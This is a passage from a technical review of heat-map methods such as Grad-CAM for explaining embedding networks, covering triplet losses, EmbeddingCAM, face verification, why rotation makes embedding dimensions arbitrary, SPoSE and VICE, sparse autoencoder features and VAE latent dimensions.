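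The same idea works for inputs of different kinds. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) applies it to CLIP, a family of models that embed pictures and captions in a common space. The method computes gradients of every embedding dimension with respect to both inputs, averages them along a path from neutral inputs to the real ones, then sums over the dimensions. This gives a score for each pair of a word and an image patch. The computation includes detail about individual dimensions, but the final sum discards it. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses these scores to predict where people look.

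Some recent methods replace the gradient. In *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning*, Liao, Akpudo and colleagues (2025) weight each channel by how close the two embeddings are in that channel. On CUB-200, their maps located 69.08% of the birds, compared with 20.23% for a method based on the gradient of the cosine. But these weights don't measure how much each channel contributes to the similarity score. A channel with values of 10 and 9 adds 90 to the dot product, and a channel with 0.1 in both images adds 0.01, yet the second gets the higher weight because its values match exactly.

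In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient maps struggle to show which property, such as texture or shape, makes images similar. They use a sparse autoencoder to find 1,500 directions in the embedding, which they call concepts. To measure a concept's importance for a pair of images, they subtract its contribution from one embedding at a time, record how far the similarity falls each time, and add the two falls. A linear function of these importances predicted the similarity of new pairs with an R² above 0.87. They then draw maps for the most important concepts, which is close to mapping single dimensions chosen by importance.

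### The triplet loss

Chen and colleagues started from the way many embedding networks learn. A triplet network sees three images at a time: an anchor, a positive image from the same class and a negative image from another class. Write x, u and v for their embeddings, scaled to unit length. The triplet loss is

L = max(0, ‖x − u‖² − ‖x − v‖² + δ)

The triplet loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin δ. Training lowers the loss over millions of triplets.

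Chen and colleagues saw two obstacles to using Grad-CAM on an embedding network. The network produces no class scores, and a single test image comes without a label or the other images needed for a triplet. Even if other images were available, nobody could tell which of them would form a valid triplet. They concluded that computing gradients for one test image was almost impossible. That is true of the triplet loss, but the gradient of a single embedding dimension can be computed from the test image alone.

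They solved this by computing the channel weights on the training images, whose labels are known, and reusing them for the test images.

1. For each training image, sample 50 triplets with a non-zero loss in which that image is the anchor.
2. Backpropagate from each loss to the anchor's last feature maps, and average the channel weights over the 50 triplets. One triplet represents only a tiny part of what the network learned from.
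3. Keep the 50 channels with the highest weights, out of 2,048, and drop the rest.
4. Store these weights next to the image's embedding.
5. For a test image, find the training image with the nearest embedding and apply its stored weights to the test image's own feature maps.

The last step needs no backward pass. It assumes that neighbours in the embedding share visible features, such as a red head, and that the same channels respond to those features in both photographs.

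The triplet loss also reduces to dimension maps. For vectors of unit length, the loss, when positive, equals 2 x·(v − u) + δ, so its gradient is that of a dot product with the reference r = 2(v − u). Dimensions on which the positive and negative images agree contribute nothing, and the others are weighted in proportion to the difference. The map therefore shows which regions affect the anchor's position between the right bird and the wrong one. Because the loss is high when the network does badly, positive regions are those that pull the anchor towards the wrong species. Chen and colleagues put the loss into the Grad-CAM formula without reversing its sign.

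They also tried using only the difference between the two distances as the target, which was significantly less accurate than using the loss. The two targets have the same gradient whenever the loss is positive, so the loss presumably did better because of which triplets were included in the average.

### EmbeddingCAM

Bachhawat (2024), in *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks*, showed that a single test image can have a whole-vector target after all. His method, EmbeddingCAM, uses the dot product between the image's embedding, before scaling to unit length, and a fixed vector called a proxy. If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer with weights wₖⱼ, the channel weights are

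αₖ = (1/Z) Σⱼ wₖⱼ rⱼ

where r is the proxy. In a classifier, a proxy with a one for the chosen class and zeros elsewhere turns this back into ordinary Grad-CAM.

Bachhawat tested two proxies. The first is the average embedding of the bird's species, scaled to unit length, and its map shows which regions make the photograph look like its species to the network. The second is the image's own embedding, also scaled to unit length, which requires no other images. The gradient of the dot product with this fixed copy equals the gradient of the embedding's length, so the map shows which regions lengthen the embedding in its current direction. Using the cosine instead would give a blank map.

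Two years earlier, Crabbé and van der Schaar had arrived at nearly the same target by starting with single dimensions. They wanted to weight each dimension's importance map by the dimension's value and sum the maps. They showed that for any method that is linear in its target, one map with the dot product as its target gives the same result without a separate computation for every dimension. If the method also divides each output exactly among the input features, the values in the combined map add up to the squared length of the embedding, apart from a constant.

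A cruder option is to add the dimensions without weights, which is equivalent to using the reference r = (1, 1, …, 1). Taha, Yang and colleagues did this for the Grad-CAM baseline in *A Generic Visualization Approach for Convolutional Neural Networks*. With a ResNet trained on the triplet loss, the baseline located 16.15% of the birds. The object itself often had negative values, so they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which raised the figure to 29.49%. The plain sum is hard to justify as a target because reversing the sign of one dimension for every image would change the sum and its map, but not the distances or the network's behaviour.

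### What heat on the bird shows

Chen et al. and Bachhawat judged their maps by the shares of total heat that fell inside the hand-drawn box and inside the bird's exact outline. Both trained a ResNet-50 with 128 embedding dimensions on 100 species of CUB-200 and tested it on the other 100.

| Study | Target | Channels | Heat inside the box | Heat on the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | None (uniform map) | – | 0.543 | 0.275 |
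| Chen and colleagues | One triplet | All | 0.615 | 0.380 |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 triplets | All | 0.643 | 0.416 |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 triplets | Top 50 | 0.760 | 0.534 |
| Bachhawat | None (uniform map) | – | 0.522 | 0.274 |
| Bachhawat | Own embedding | All | 0.776 | 0.543 |
| Bachhawat | Own embedding | Top 50 | 0.757 | 0.520 |
| Bachhawat | Species average | All | 0.789 | 0.551 |
| Bachhawat | Species average | Top 50 | 0.764 | 0.524 |

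A uniform map scores above one half because the box takes up more than half of the average cropped photograph. Keeping only the top 50 channels raised the scores for the triplet loss considerably but slightly lowered those for EmbeddingCAM, so the selection seems to correct a weakness specific to the triplet loss. Grad-CAM++, a variant that also uses second derivatives, scored 0.772 inside the box from a single triplet with all channels. In the test that compares boxes, Chen and colleagues located 79.7% of the birds, slightly more than the 77.6% and 76.8% for Bachhawat's two proxies.

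None of these numbers shows that a map explains the embedding. A Grad-CAM map takes its locations from the activations, and in a network trained on birds, the last layer is likely to be active mainly on the bird. Almost any positive mixture of its channels will then put heat in the right place. The results of Chen and colleagues are consistent with this, since their best score comes from weights that belong to a different photograph. When they replaced the training images with 50 cluster averages, the score fell only from 0.760 to 0.750, and the single highest-weighted channel alone scored 0.68, more than all 2,048 together. Even with a target of the wrong sign, the map put heat on the bird. A plain average of the feature maps, without gradients, would have been a useful baseline.

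An accurate map can also score badly on this test. If a network recognizes a duck partly by the water around it, a faithful map has heat outside the box. Zhu and colleagues used low scores to diagnose networks. They trained two that had almost the same accuracy on the training images, about 83%. Maps of the one trained with the triplet loss located fewer birds and put more heat on the background, and that network also did worse on new species, with 60.55% against 65.45%. They reasonably attributed the misplaced heat to the network, but the same low score could equally come from a bad map. The test is even less informative for single dimensions, because a dimension for red heads and one for long beaks would both score well for heat on the bird.

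When Chen and colleagues applied the bird network to everyday photographs, its heat maps usually highlighted the bird but in one case highlighted a dog. They also made heat maps from the training loss of a network that compares house prices using satellite pictures. These maps highlighted mostly houses and sometimes roads, and Chen and colleagues called the results "informative but not very conclusive".

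### Gradients from every dimension in face verification

Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, introduced the method described earlier that adds up one pixel-gradient map per embedding dimension. They designed it for face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They argue that the gradient of the final similarity score is noisy, and that the gradient of an important dimension can vanish on the way back to the image. They therefore take the absolute value of each dimension's gradient map and divide the map by its overall size, so that dimensions with small gradients still contribute to the sum.

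The weight of dimension j in the sum is

qⱼ = êⱼ r̂ⱼ − t/N

where N is the number of dimensions and t is the similarity above which the system accepts the pair. These weights add up to c − t, the amount by which the pair clears or misses the threshold. Positive totals form a map of similar regions and negative totals a map of dissimilar ones, so the method can explain a rejection as well as an acceptance.

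Lu and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels in the order given by the map and tracking verification accuracy. This produces a deletion score, which is lower for a more precise map. On a standard set of face photographs, their similarity maps had a deletion score of 24.18%, compared with 25.98% for maps from the gradient of the whole score. The gap was wider for the dissimilarity maps, at 44.03% against 49.72%. Treating the dimensions separately seems to help somewhat, mainly for explaining rejections.

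The improvement depends on the rescaling and the absolute values. If Lu and colleagues had summed the raw gradient maps with the weights rⱼ, they would have got the gradient of the dot product, by the same argument as for Grad-CAM. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so the maps don't show whether a region raises or lowers a dimension.

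## When a single dimension has a meaning of its own

Each class score has a name because people chose the classes before training, but an embedding dimension has only a position in a list. A heat map of dimension 208 may accurately show which regions raise its value, even if that value represents nothing in particular. Crabbé and van der Schaar raised this objection to explaining single dimensions, and simple algebra shows that they are right about many networks.

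### Why rotation makes dimensions arbitrary

Suppose that an embedding has two dimensions, "transparent" and "woven". A photograph of a wineglass has the embedding (3, 0) and a photograph of a rug has (0, 3). Rotating the embedding counterclockwise by 45 degrees turns every pair of values (a, b) into (0.71a − 0.71b, 0.71a + 0.71b):

| | Wineglass | Rug | Dot product | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
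| Original | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 4.24 |
| Rotated by 45° | (2.12, 2.12) | (−2.12, 2.12) | 0 | 4.24 |

The dot product, the distance and the lengths of both embeddings stay the same, so a system that ranks photographs by similarity or decides whether two faces match will behave exactly as before. But the dimensions have changed. The wineglass and the rug now have the same value on the second dimension, and it would be hard to name that dimension sensibly.

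The same holds for any number of dimensions, because (Rx)·(Rx′) = x·x′ for every rotation matrix R. In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply this identity to training. If the training objective depends only on distances or dot products between embeddings, with no other constraint, then any rotation of a best solution is equally good. This covers the triplet loss and most contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of one photograph and dissimilar embeddings to different photographs. Wang and colleagues found that in an ordinary contrastive network, the images with the highest values on a single dimension often came from unrelated classes, such as deer and airplanes.

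The heat maps rotate along with the dimensions. Because the unrectified map is linear in its target, the maps of the two new dimensions are

M′₁ = 0.71 (M_transparent − M_woven)

M′₂ = 0.71 (M_transparent + M_woven)

If the "woven" map of the wineglass photograph is blank, both new dimensions highlight the glass. If the "transparent" map of the rug photograph is blank, the second new dimension highlights the rug, while the first has only negative values there, which the ReLU sets to zero. All these maps are correct for their targets, but nobody would have chosen those targets.

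A map of the dot product with a reference image doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same when you rotate both images' embeddings together: Σⱼ r′ⱼ M′ⱼ = Σⱼ rⱼ Mⱼ. Lu and colleagues lose this advantage of using similarity scores as targets by taking absolute values before they add the dimensions' maps.

Classifiers are a partial exception. A class score is a dot product between the embedding and that class's weights, so rotating both would leave every score unchanged. But most rotations would give the embedding negative values, which the ReLU on VGG-16's penultimate layer can't produce. The ReLU therefore fixes the embedding's 4,096 axes, but it doesn't make them meaningful. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that individual units in vision networks often mix several concepts.

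### What non-negativity and sparsity add

Researchers can also impose such a constraint on purpose. In the table above, the rotation gives the rug a value of −2.12, so requiring every value to be zero or more rules out that rotation. It also rules out rotating by 45 degrees the other way, which moves the wineglass to (2.12, −2.12). Swapping the two dimensions is the only change that preserves the distances and keeps both photographs' values non-negative, and it affects the dimensions' order but not their meaning.

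The rule works this well because each photograph has only one of the two properties. If the photographs instead showed a glass on a woven tablecloth, at (3, 1), and a rug with a glass standing on it, at (1, 3), both embeddings could rotate by up to 18.4 degrees in either direction before a value turned negative. Non-negativity alone would then leave a range of possible dimensions.

A sparsity penalty narrows the range. It adds up all the values and prefers solutions with a small total, which pushes many values to zero:

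| Rotation | Glass on a tablecloth | Rug with a glass on it | Total of all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 8 |
| 18.4° clockwise | (3.16, 0) | (1.90, 2.53) | 7.59 |
| 18.4° counterclockwise | (2.53, 1.90) | (0, 3.16) | 7.59 |

The dot product is 6 in every row. The penalty narrows the whole range to two candidates but doesn't distinguish between them, and it excludes the original dimensions, the only ones with clear names. More photographs might resolve this. Adding the plain wineglass and the plain rug would rule out both rotations and restore the original dimensions.

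Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under a simplified model of the training data, if every hidden class has at least one image that belongs only to that class, the non-negative solution is unique except for the order and scale of its dimensions. They consider this condition mild, and it may be for classes such as car models, but it seems harder to meet for properties like "transparent", since every transparent object also has a shape and a size. Even a unique solution may not be one that people can interpret.

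In practice, the non-negativity constraint helps mainly in a small number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues added a ReLU to the output of a contrastive network, after which about 90% of the dimensions were zero for any given image. They measured how much information each dimension carried that the others did not. The ten best dimensions had an average score of 5.93 with the constraint and 0.79 without it, but the average over all dimensions was 0.48 with it and 0.47 without it. In some runs, some dimensions were never active, for example 86 out of 512.

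### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

The best-known dimensions of this kind come from human judgments. In *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed online workers photographs of three objects, without captions, and asked which was the odd one out. Choosing the odd one out is the same as choosing the most similar pair, and that choice depends on all three objects. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine. The data set has about 1.45 million such choices among 1,854 kinds of object, which covers 0.13% of all possible triplets.

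Their method, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), gives each object i a list of non-negative values xᵢ and uses the dot product as the similarity of two objects. The probability that someone picks objects i and j as the most similar pair, when the third object is k, is

p = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

For example, suppose the dimensions are "transparent" and "animal", and a wineglass has the values (2, 0), a window (1.5, 0) and a cat (0, 2). The wineglass and the window have a dot product of 3, and the other two pairs have a dot product of 0. The model then predicts that people will pick the cat as the odd one out with a probability of e³/(e³ + 2), or about 91%.

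Only dot products appear in this formula, so the choices by themselves could never fix the axes. The constraints have to do that. SPoSE looks for the non-negative values that minimize

−Σ log p(chosen pair) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ

where the first sum runs over all the recorded choices, xᵢⱼ is the value of object i on dimension j, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions. The penalty shrank many of them almost to zero, and after discarding those they had 49. The typical object had non-zero values on 14.

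The penalty removes surplus dimensions by merging similar ones. Two nearly identical dimensions contribute almost the same to every dot product as a single dimension with values √2 times as large, but the single dimension adds about 29% less to the penalty. Merging can also combine related properties, so a heat map of a merged dimension might cover regions that a person would want to keep apart.

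The 49 dimensions predicted 63.7% of new choices, close to the estimated ceiling of 67.3%. Some correspond to categories, such as animals, others to materials, such as metal and wood, and at least one to the colour red. But when Zheng and colleagues repeated the fit from different random starting points, an average of only 38.75 dimensions in one run correlated at 0.8 or more with a dimension in another, so about a fifth of the dimensions depended on the starting point.

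Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *VICE* (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings). VICE uses the same choice model but estimates a mean and a standard deviation for every value, so researchers can see how certain each one is. It also replaces the SPoSE sparsity penalty, which shrinks large and small values alike and implies a distribution that did not match the values SPoSE produced. The replacement is a "spike-and-slab" prior, which assumes that values come from a mixture of two bell curves centred on zero. The narrow curve covers objects to which the dimension doesn't apply, and the wide curve lets the others take large values.

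VICE also uses the uncertainty estimates to determine how many dimensions to keep. For each dimension, it counts the objects whose value is above zero with a probability of at least 95%, and drops the dimension if there are five or fewer such objects. SPoSE relied instead on a threshold chosen by the user. Across 20 random starts on the same kind of object data, VICE kept 44 dimensions on average and SPoSE kept 52. By the 0.8 criterion, 87% of the VICE dimensions were reproducible, compared with 81% for SPoSE.

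Both methods predicted human choices equally well, with accuracies of 63.8% and 63.7%. The methods differed more on a set of 36 foods, where VICE needed 5 dimensions and SPoSE needed 16 to reach about 69% accuracy. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a particular set of dimensions is the right one. The result may also depend on who makes the choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that a chef may classify food differently from other people.

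Neither method needs the choices to come from a person. When they come from a network, as for the 70 dimensions of VGG-16, the meaning of the dimensions depends on what the network treats as similar, and people may not recognize that meaning.

### Dimensions that recur across networks

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, May 2026) examined how often that happens. The researchers ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of the 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they converted the distance between the penultimate-layer embeddings of every pair of photographs into a similarity from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's embedding would not change these similarities, so they do not depend on the network's arbitrary choice of axes.

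They then used non-negative matrix factorization to find 50 new dimensions for each model. The method searches for a non-negative table W, with one row per photograph and one column per dimension, that brings WWᵀ as close as possible to the table of similarities, S. Each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two photographs' values, so this resembles SPoSE without the simulated choices. This produced 8,100 dimensions across all the models.

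Mahner, Roth and colleagues scored how widely each dimension is shared across models. They measured the agreement between two dimensions as the squared cosine between their values over all the photographs, then paired the 50 dimensions of one model with the 50 of another, one to one, to maximize total agreement. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for chance. A score of 1 would mean that every model has the same dimension. The actual scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54.

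Next they grouped similar dimensions and picked 1,059 representatives for people to label. Each rater saw the 64 photographs with the highest values on a dimension, each showing a different kind of object, and decided whether they shared a concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither. Raters chose "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions but only 4% of the most shared. They labelled 80% of the most shared dimensions as being about a concept, alone or with a visual property.

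These labels are noisy. The median rater agreed with the majority on 67% of the dimensions, and when the researchers split the raters in half, the two groups typically chose the same label only 57% of the time. But according to a revised version of the paper, raters agreed most on "neither", so the contrast between 78% and 4% is probably more reliable than the finer distinctions. Raters who disagreed with a "visual" label mostly chose "neither", which suggests that some of the supposedly meaningless dimensions represent subtle textures.

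Mahner, Roth and colleagues tested how much each dimension matters by removing one at a time and measuring how much worse the rest reproduced the similarities. The loss had almost no relation to the dimension's universality, with a median correlation of 0.08 within models. Unshared dimensions, including those no one can name, contribute about as much to the network's similarities as shared ones such as "animals".

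This suggests first mapping the dimensions that recur both across networks and across repeated fits to the same network. The second check takes less work and rules out more dimensions than one might expect. In the revised version, dimensions from repeated factorizations of the same model had a median agreement of 0.84, but individual dimensions ranged from 0.23 to 0.995. A heat map for a dimension near the bottom of that range partly reflects the random starting point of the factorization.

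A dimension that recurs across networks isn't necessarily meaningful, though. Untrained networks with random weights shared almost nothing with trained ones, scoring 0.047 on average, but they averaged 0.223 when compared with one another, against 0.196 for the trained models. Some shared dimensions may therefore come from the photographs and the design of the networks rather than from anything learned. People still have to look at the highest-scoring images, ideally without knowing what the researcher hopes to find.

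Mapping only the dimensions with clear names is reasonable for illustrating a property that a network represents. It isn't enough for explaining the similarities the network computes between images, because the unnamed dimensions account for as much of that similarity structure as the named ones. Researchers who map only the nameable dimensions should report how many they left out. Maps may help to name the others. If the maps of an unnamed dimension cover the handle in many photographs, "handle" is a guess worth testing. Maps can also cast doubt on an existing name. Raters see whole photographs, so they may label a dimension "dogs" when it responds partly to grass.

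The choice of layer affects whether a dimension's name is likely to be conceptual or visual. When the researchers repeated the analysis at three earlier layers, widely shared dimensions were again more interpretable. But near the input, raters labelled only 3% of the dimensions as purely conceptual and another 14% as both conceptual and visual.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, such as the one Flovik trained on ResNet-18, finds dimensions by reconstructing activations instead of similarities. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026), which uses such features to label the traits of organisms, gives the standard form. For a list of activations h, the autoencoder computes feature values s and a reconstruction ĥ:

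s = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d s + b_d

Here Wₑ and W_d are learned tables of weights, and bₑ and b_d are constants. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, often plus λ times the sum of the feature values. There are often thousands of features, usually far more than there are activations, and each is a possible target for a heat map.

Without the ReLU and the penalty, the rotation argument would apply here, since one could rotate s, undo the rotation in W_d and get the same reconstruction from entirely different features. Most rotations would produce negative values, which the ReLU forbids, or increase the penalty. As with SPoSE, this restricts the choice of features but doesn't guarantee that each one has a meaning. Variational autoencoders also reconstruct their input, but use other means to encourage separately meaningful latent dimensions.

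Most recent work applies these autoencoders to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains the autoencoder on the tokens of models such as CLIP and DINOv2. Every patch has its own value for every feature, so colouring the patches by a feature's value shows where it is active without using gradients. A user can also select a patch and look for similar examples in other images. Flovik's features each have only one value for the whole image, so he needed Grad-FAM to locate them.

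*D-Scope* (2026) uses activations in a similar way for diffusion transformers, which generate images. For each feature, it takes at most one patch per image, centred on a token where the feature is active, and keeps the patches with the largest activations across the collection as visual evidence for what the feature represents.

Such displays show where a feature is active, which may not be the region that caused the activation. In a transformer, self-attention lets every token draw on every other at each layer, so a token in a late layer can hold information from anywhere in the image. Han and colleagues describe a CLIP feature they named "Despair". In one picture, it was most active on a patch of bare floor, while the evidence for it was a heap of spilled pills elsewhere. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

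To find the cause, Han and colleagues take the feature's activation at one token as the target and trace it back to the input patches. They prefer AttnLRP, which passes shares of the activation backwards through the network layer by layer, with special rules for self-attention. To check the maps, they started from a blank image, inserted patches in the order each map ranked them, and recorded how quickly the feature became active again. Patches ranked by attribution restored it much faster than patches ranked by activation, and AttnLRP did better than plain gradients. Attribution gave a modest improvement even for features that were active in the right place.

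Only some features show this mismatch. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand and marked those whose most active patches lay away from the evidence. They found few before layer 9, all active only at the class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the features included abstract ones such as "three" and "knight in armour". The researchers acknowledge that such judgments are subjective, and 100 features per layer is a small sample.

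A Grad-CAM map computed from the tokens of a late layer would probably share this weakness, because its locations also come from the activations. For the "Despair" feature, it could highlight the floor.

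## Heat maps for the latent dimensions of variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. It learns without labels, as a sparse autoencoder does, but it constrains the list differently. The encoder, the half of the network that compresses, outputs two numbers for each latent dimension j: a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The program then draws the latent value at random from the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation:

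zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ εⱼ

Here εⱼ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other half of the network, the decoder, turns the latent vector z back into an image. Training minimizes

L = reconstruction error + β · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from the standard normal distribution. The original VAE has β = 1. A variant called the β-VAE uses a higher value in the hope of disentanglement, which means that each latent dimension responds to one factor of variation, such as the size of a shape, and ignores the others.

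The standard normal distribution looks the same after any rotation, so it alone would leave the axes arbitrary. But the encoder models the uncertainty of each dimension separately, and most rotations would introduce correlations that it can't represent. This tends to fix the axes, though it doesn't guarantee that each one has a meaning.

### One map per latent dimension

Liu and colleagues run an image through the encoder, sample a latent vector, and apply Grad-CAM to each entry zⱼ in turn, using the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Most of their encoders have 32 latent dimensions.

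In most of these encoders, a fully connected layer of 1,024 units lies between the last feature maps and the latent vector, so the heat map's values need not add up to the latent value. The layer can also weight the same feature map differently at different positions. This is a problem for dimensions that encode an object's position, which VAEs often learn. Suppose a channel responds to a square wherever it appears, and a latent dimension rises as the square moves to the right. The channel's gradients are then positive on the right of the grid and negative on the left. If they average to zero, the channel's weight is zero and the map is blank, even though the dimension depends entirely on the square.

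### What sampling does to the map

The encoder computes both μⱼ and σⱼ from the feature maps, so the random draw affects the map as well as the value. For one dimension, the unrectified map of the sampled value is

M_z(p) = M_μ(p) + ε M_σ(p)

where M_μ and M_σ are the maps of the mean and the standard deviation. Two runs on the same photograph give different maps because ε differs, and a region that affects only the encoder's uncertainty appears with a random sign.

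Liu and colleagues point out that repeated sampling yields a distribution of maps, which a user could summarize by its average. They leave more general ways of showing the distribution to future research. Before the ReLU, every map is M_μ plus some multiple of M_σ, so these two maps describe the distribution completely, and its average is M_μ.

Averaging after the ReLU is less safe because it can make a position look like evidence for the dimension when it has no effect on the mean. For example, where M_μ is 0 and M_σ is 1, the rectified value is ε when ε is positive and 0 otherwise, which averages to about 0.4. Using μⱼ as the target avoids this problem and makes the map reproducible.

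If the decoder doesn't use a dimension, the KL term pushes its mean towards 0 and its standard deviation towards 1 for every image. The sampled value is then almost pure noise, but rescaling can still make the dimension's heat map bright. It is therefore worth checking how much a dimension's mean varies between images before interpreting its map.

### Evidence from anomaly detection

Only Liu and colleagues' example pictures concern single dimensions directly. Each dimension's map is bright in similar places across several images, and they call these explanations consistent, but they report no score for consistency. Consistency is also a weak test, because similar images have similar feature maps, and almost any fixed set of channel weights would turn those into similar heat maps.

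The maps that Liu and colleagues scored come from anomaly detection, where the target is the sum of the latent means rather than a single dimension. They trained the VAEs for this task on normal images only. When they trained a VAE on handwritten 1s and gave it a 7, the map highlighted the horizontal bar at the top, which is the main difference between the two digits.

On the video of the pedestrian walkway, the maps had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the usual method, which marks the pixels that the VAE reconstructs badly. Liu and colleagues also tested the maps on MVTec-AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of products and materials, some with defects. Their maps had the highest AUROC in 7 of the 15 categories, including 0.98 for hazelnuts and 0.97 for screws. Six of the 7 were among the 10 object categories, and the other was leather, one of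 the 5 textures. The maps' average AUROC over all 15 categories was 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 of an autoencoder trained with a measure of structural similarity.

The AUROC can be high even when the outline of a small defect is poor. For screws, the best overlap between the marked area and the true defect was only 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match.

The sum of the means is an odd target for this purpose. An unusual image should have latent values far from the standard normal distribution, but a sum doesn't measure distance. For example, means of 3 and −3 add up to zero. Liu and colleagues used the plain sum for their results, but they also describe a target based on the difference between the latent distribution of the normal images and that of the test image. This target subtracts the test image's means, which reverses the sign of their gradients, so the ReLU would tend to keep the regions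 that it removes from the map of the plain sum.

*Paper Replication*, an independent report for the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020, repeated the experiments over four weeks and got less favourable results overall. Its results were similar for the handwritten digits, the only experiment the published code covered. On the walkway video, the method did worse than the replicators' own baseline, and their results on MVTec-AD did not support the claim of state-of-the-art performance. The replicators found the paper unclear on details and had to write much of the code themselves, so some of the gap may come from differences in implementation.

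Silva-Rodríguez, Naranjo and Dolz (2022), in *Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation*, tested the method on brain scans. They used the variant that computes a map for each latent dimension and then combines them, and compared it with other ways of finding tumours and bleeding. Besides the AUROC, they report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which penalizes false alarms more heavily when few pixels are abnormal:

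| Method | Tumours, AUROC | Tumours, AUPRC | Bleeding, AUROC | Bleeding, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Grad-CAM maps of the latent dimensions | 0.941 | 0.312 | 0.955 | 0.157 |
| Reconstruction error of a VAE | 0.940 | 0.273 | 0.962 | 0.167 |
| Pixel brightness after contrast adjustment | 0.972 | 0.725 | 0.963 | 0.313 |
| Plain activation maps from a VAE trained to spread them evenly | 0.988 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.420 |

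Grad-CAM was roughly level with reconstruction error, and simply marking bright pixels beat both. The best method, their own, uses no gradients.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues dropped the gradients after finding that the Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary VAE had a correlation of 0.98 with a plain average of its feature maps. They concluded that the gradients mainly rescale the map and found no other benefit from them. If the same were true of single dimensions, every dimension would get nearly the same map for a given image, apart from its sign and brightness. Their comparison doesn't show this, because it did not examine the dimensions separately. They also took the maps in their brain-scan tests from the first block of the encoder, whereas Liu and colleagues normally use the last layer, where channels tend to be more specialized. Still, the result shows that a map can find anomalies well without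 containing any information about a particular latent dimension.

*Attention Map-guided Two-stage Anomaly Detection using Hard Augmentation* (2021) adds that Grad-CAM can miss the important region if the VAE is badly trained, and that nothing in the training rewards an accurate outline. Both criticisms are about using the maps to detect defects. A map that misses a defect may still accurately show what a badly trained encoder responds to.

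### A training loss that pushes maps apart

Liu and colleagues also used the maps during training, to improve disentanglement. Their attention disentanglement loss takes the rectified maps A and B of two latent dimensions and measures their overlap:

L_AD = 2 Σₚ min(A(p), B(p)) / Σₚ [A(p) + B(p)]

The loss is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that never overlap. For example, if A has the values 2, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions and B has 0, 1, 2 and 0, the minimum is 1 at the second position and 0 elsewhere. The values in the two maps add up to 6, so the loss is 2 × 1/6, or about 0.33. Liu and colleagues added this term, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training objective of FactorVAE, a VAE that encourages its latent dimensions to be statistically independent.

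They trained the network on dSprites, which contains 737,280 small black-and-white images of squares, ellipses and hearts. A program generated the images from known factors, including position and scale, so researchers can measure disentanglement. To compute the FactorVAE metric, they hold one factor fixed while varying the others, find the latent dimension that changes least, and check how reliably that dimension identifies the fixed factor. The best score was about 0.90 for FactorVAE with the new loss, 0.82 for ordinary FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE. The two versions of FactorVAE had about the same reconstruction error. *Paper Replication* found a smaller improvement over the baseline.

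This is reasonable evidence that the loss helps training, but not that the maps are correct, because the metric uses only the latent values and the known factors. Liu and colleagues also show that the maps of the two most active dimensions overlap in the ordinary FactorVAE and separate after training with the new loss. But the loss rewards that separation, so the maps would probably separate even if the dimensions had not come to depend on different parts of the image.

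It is also unclear whether maps of different dimensions should highlight different regions. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 VAEs on dSprites and another 120 on handwritten digits, with three values of β. They mapped each latent dimension using Gradient SHAP, which computes gradients back to the pixels, rather than Grad-CAM. If stronger disentanglement made the dimensions depend on different image regions, their maps would become less correlated as β rose. The correlation between maps fell slightly with β for the digits (rank correlation −0.15) but rose for dSprites (0.43).

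Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with a shape's position and scale. These are separate factors, but an encoder can infer both from the shape's edges. Accurate maps of two perfectly disentangled dimensions would cover the same edges, and the loss of Liu and colleagues would penalize that overlap. The loss may still improve the dimensions by forcing them to depend on different evidence, but the user can't tell from a low loss whether the maps are right.

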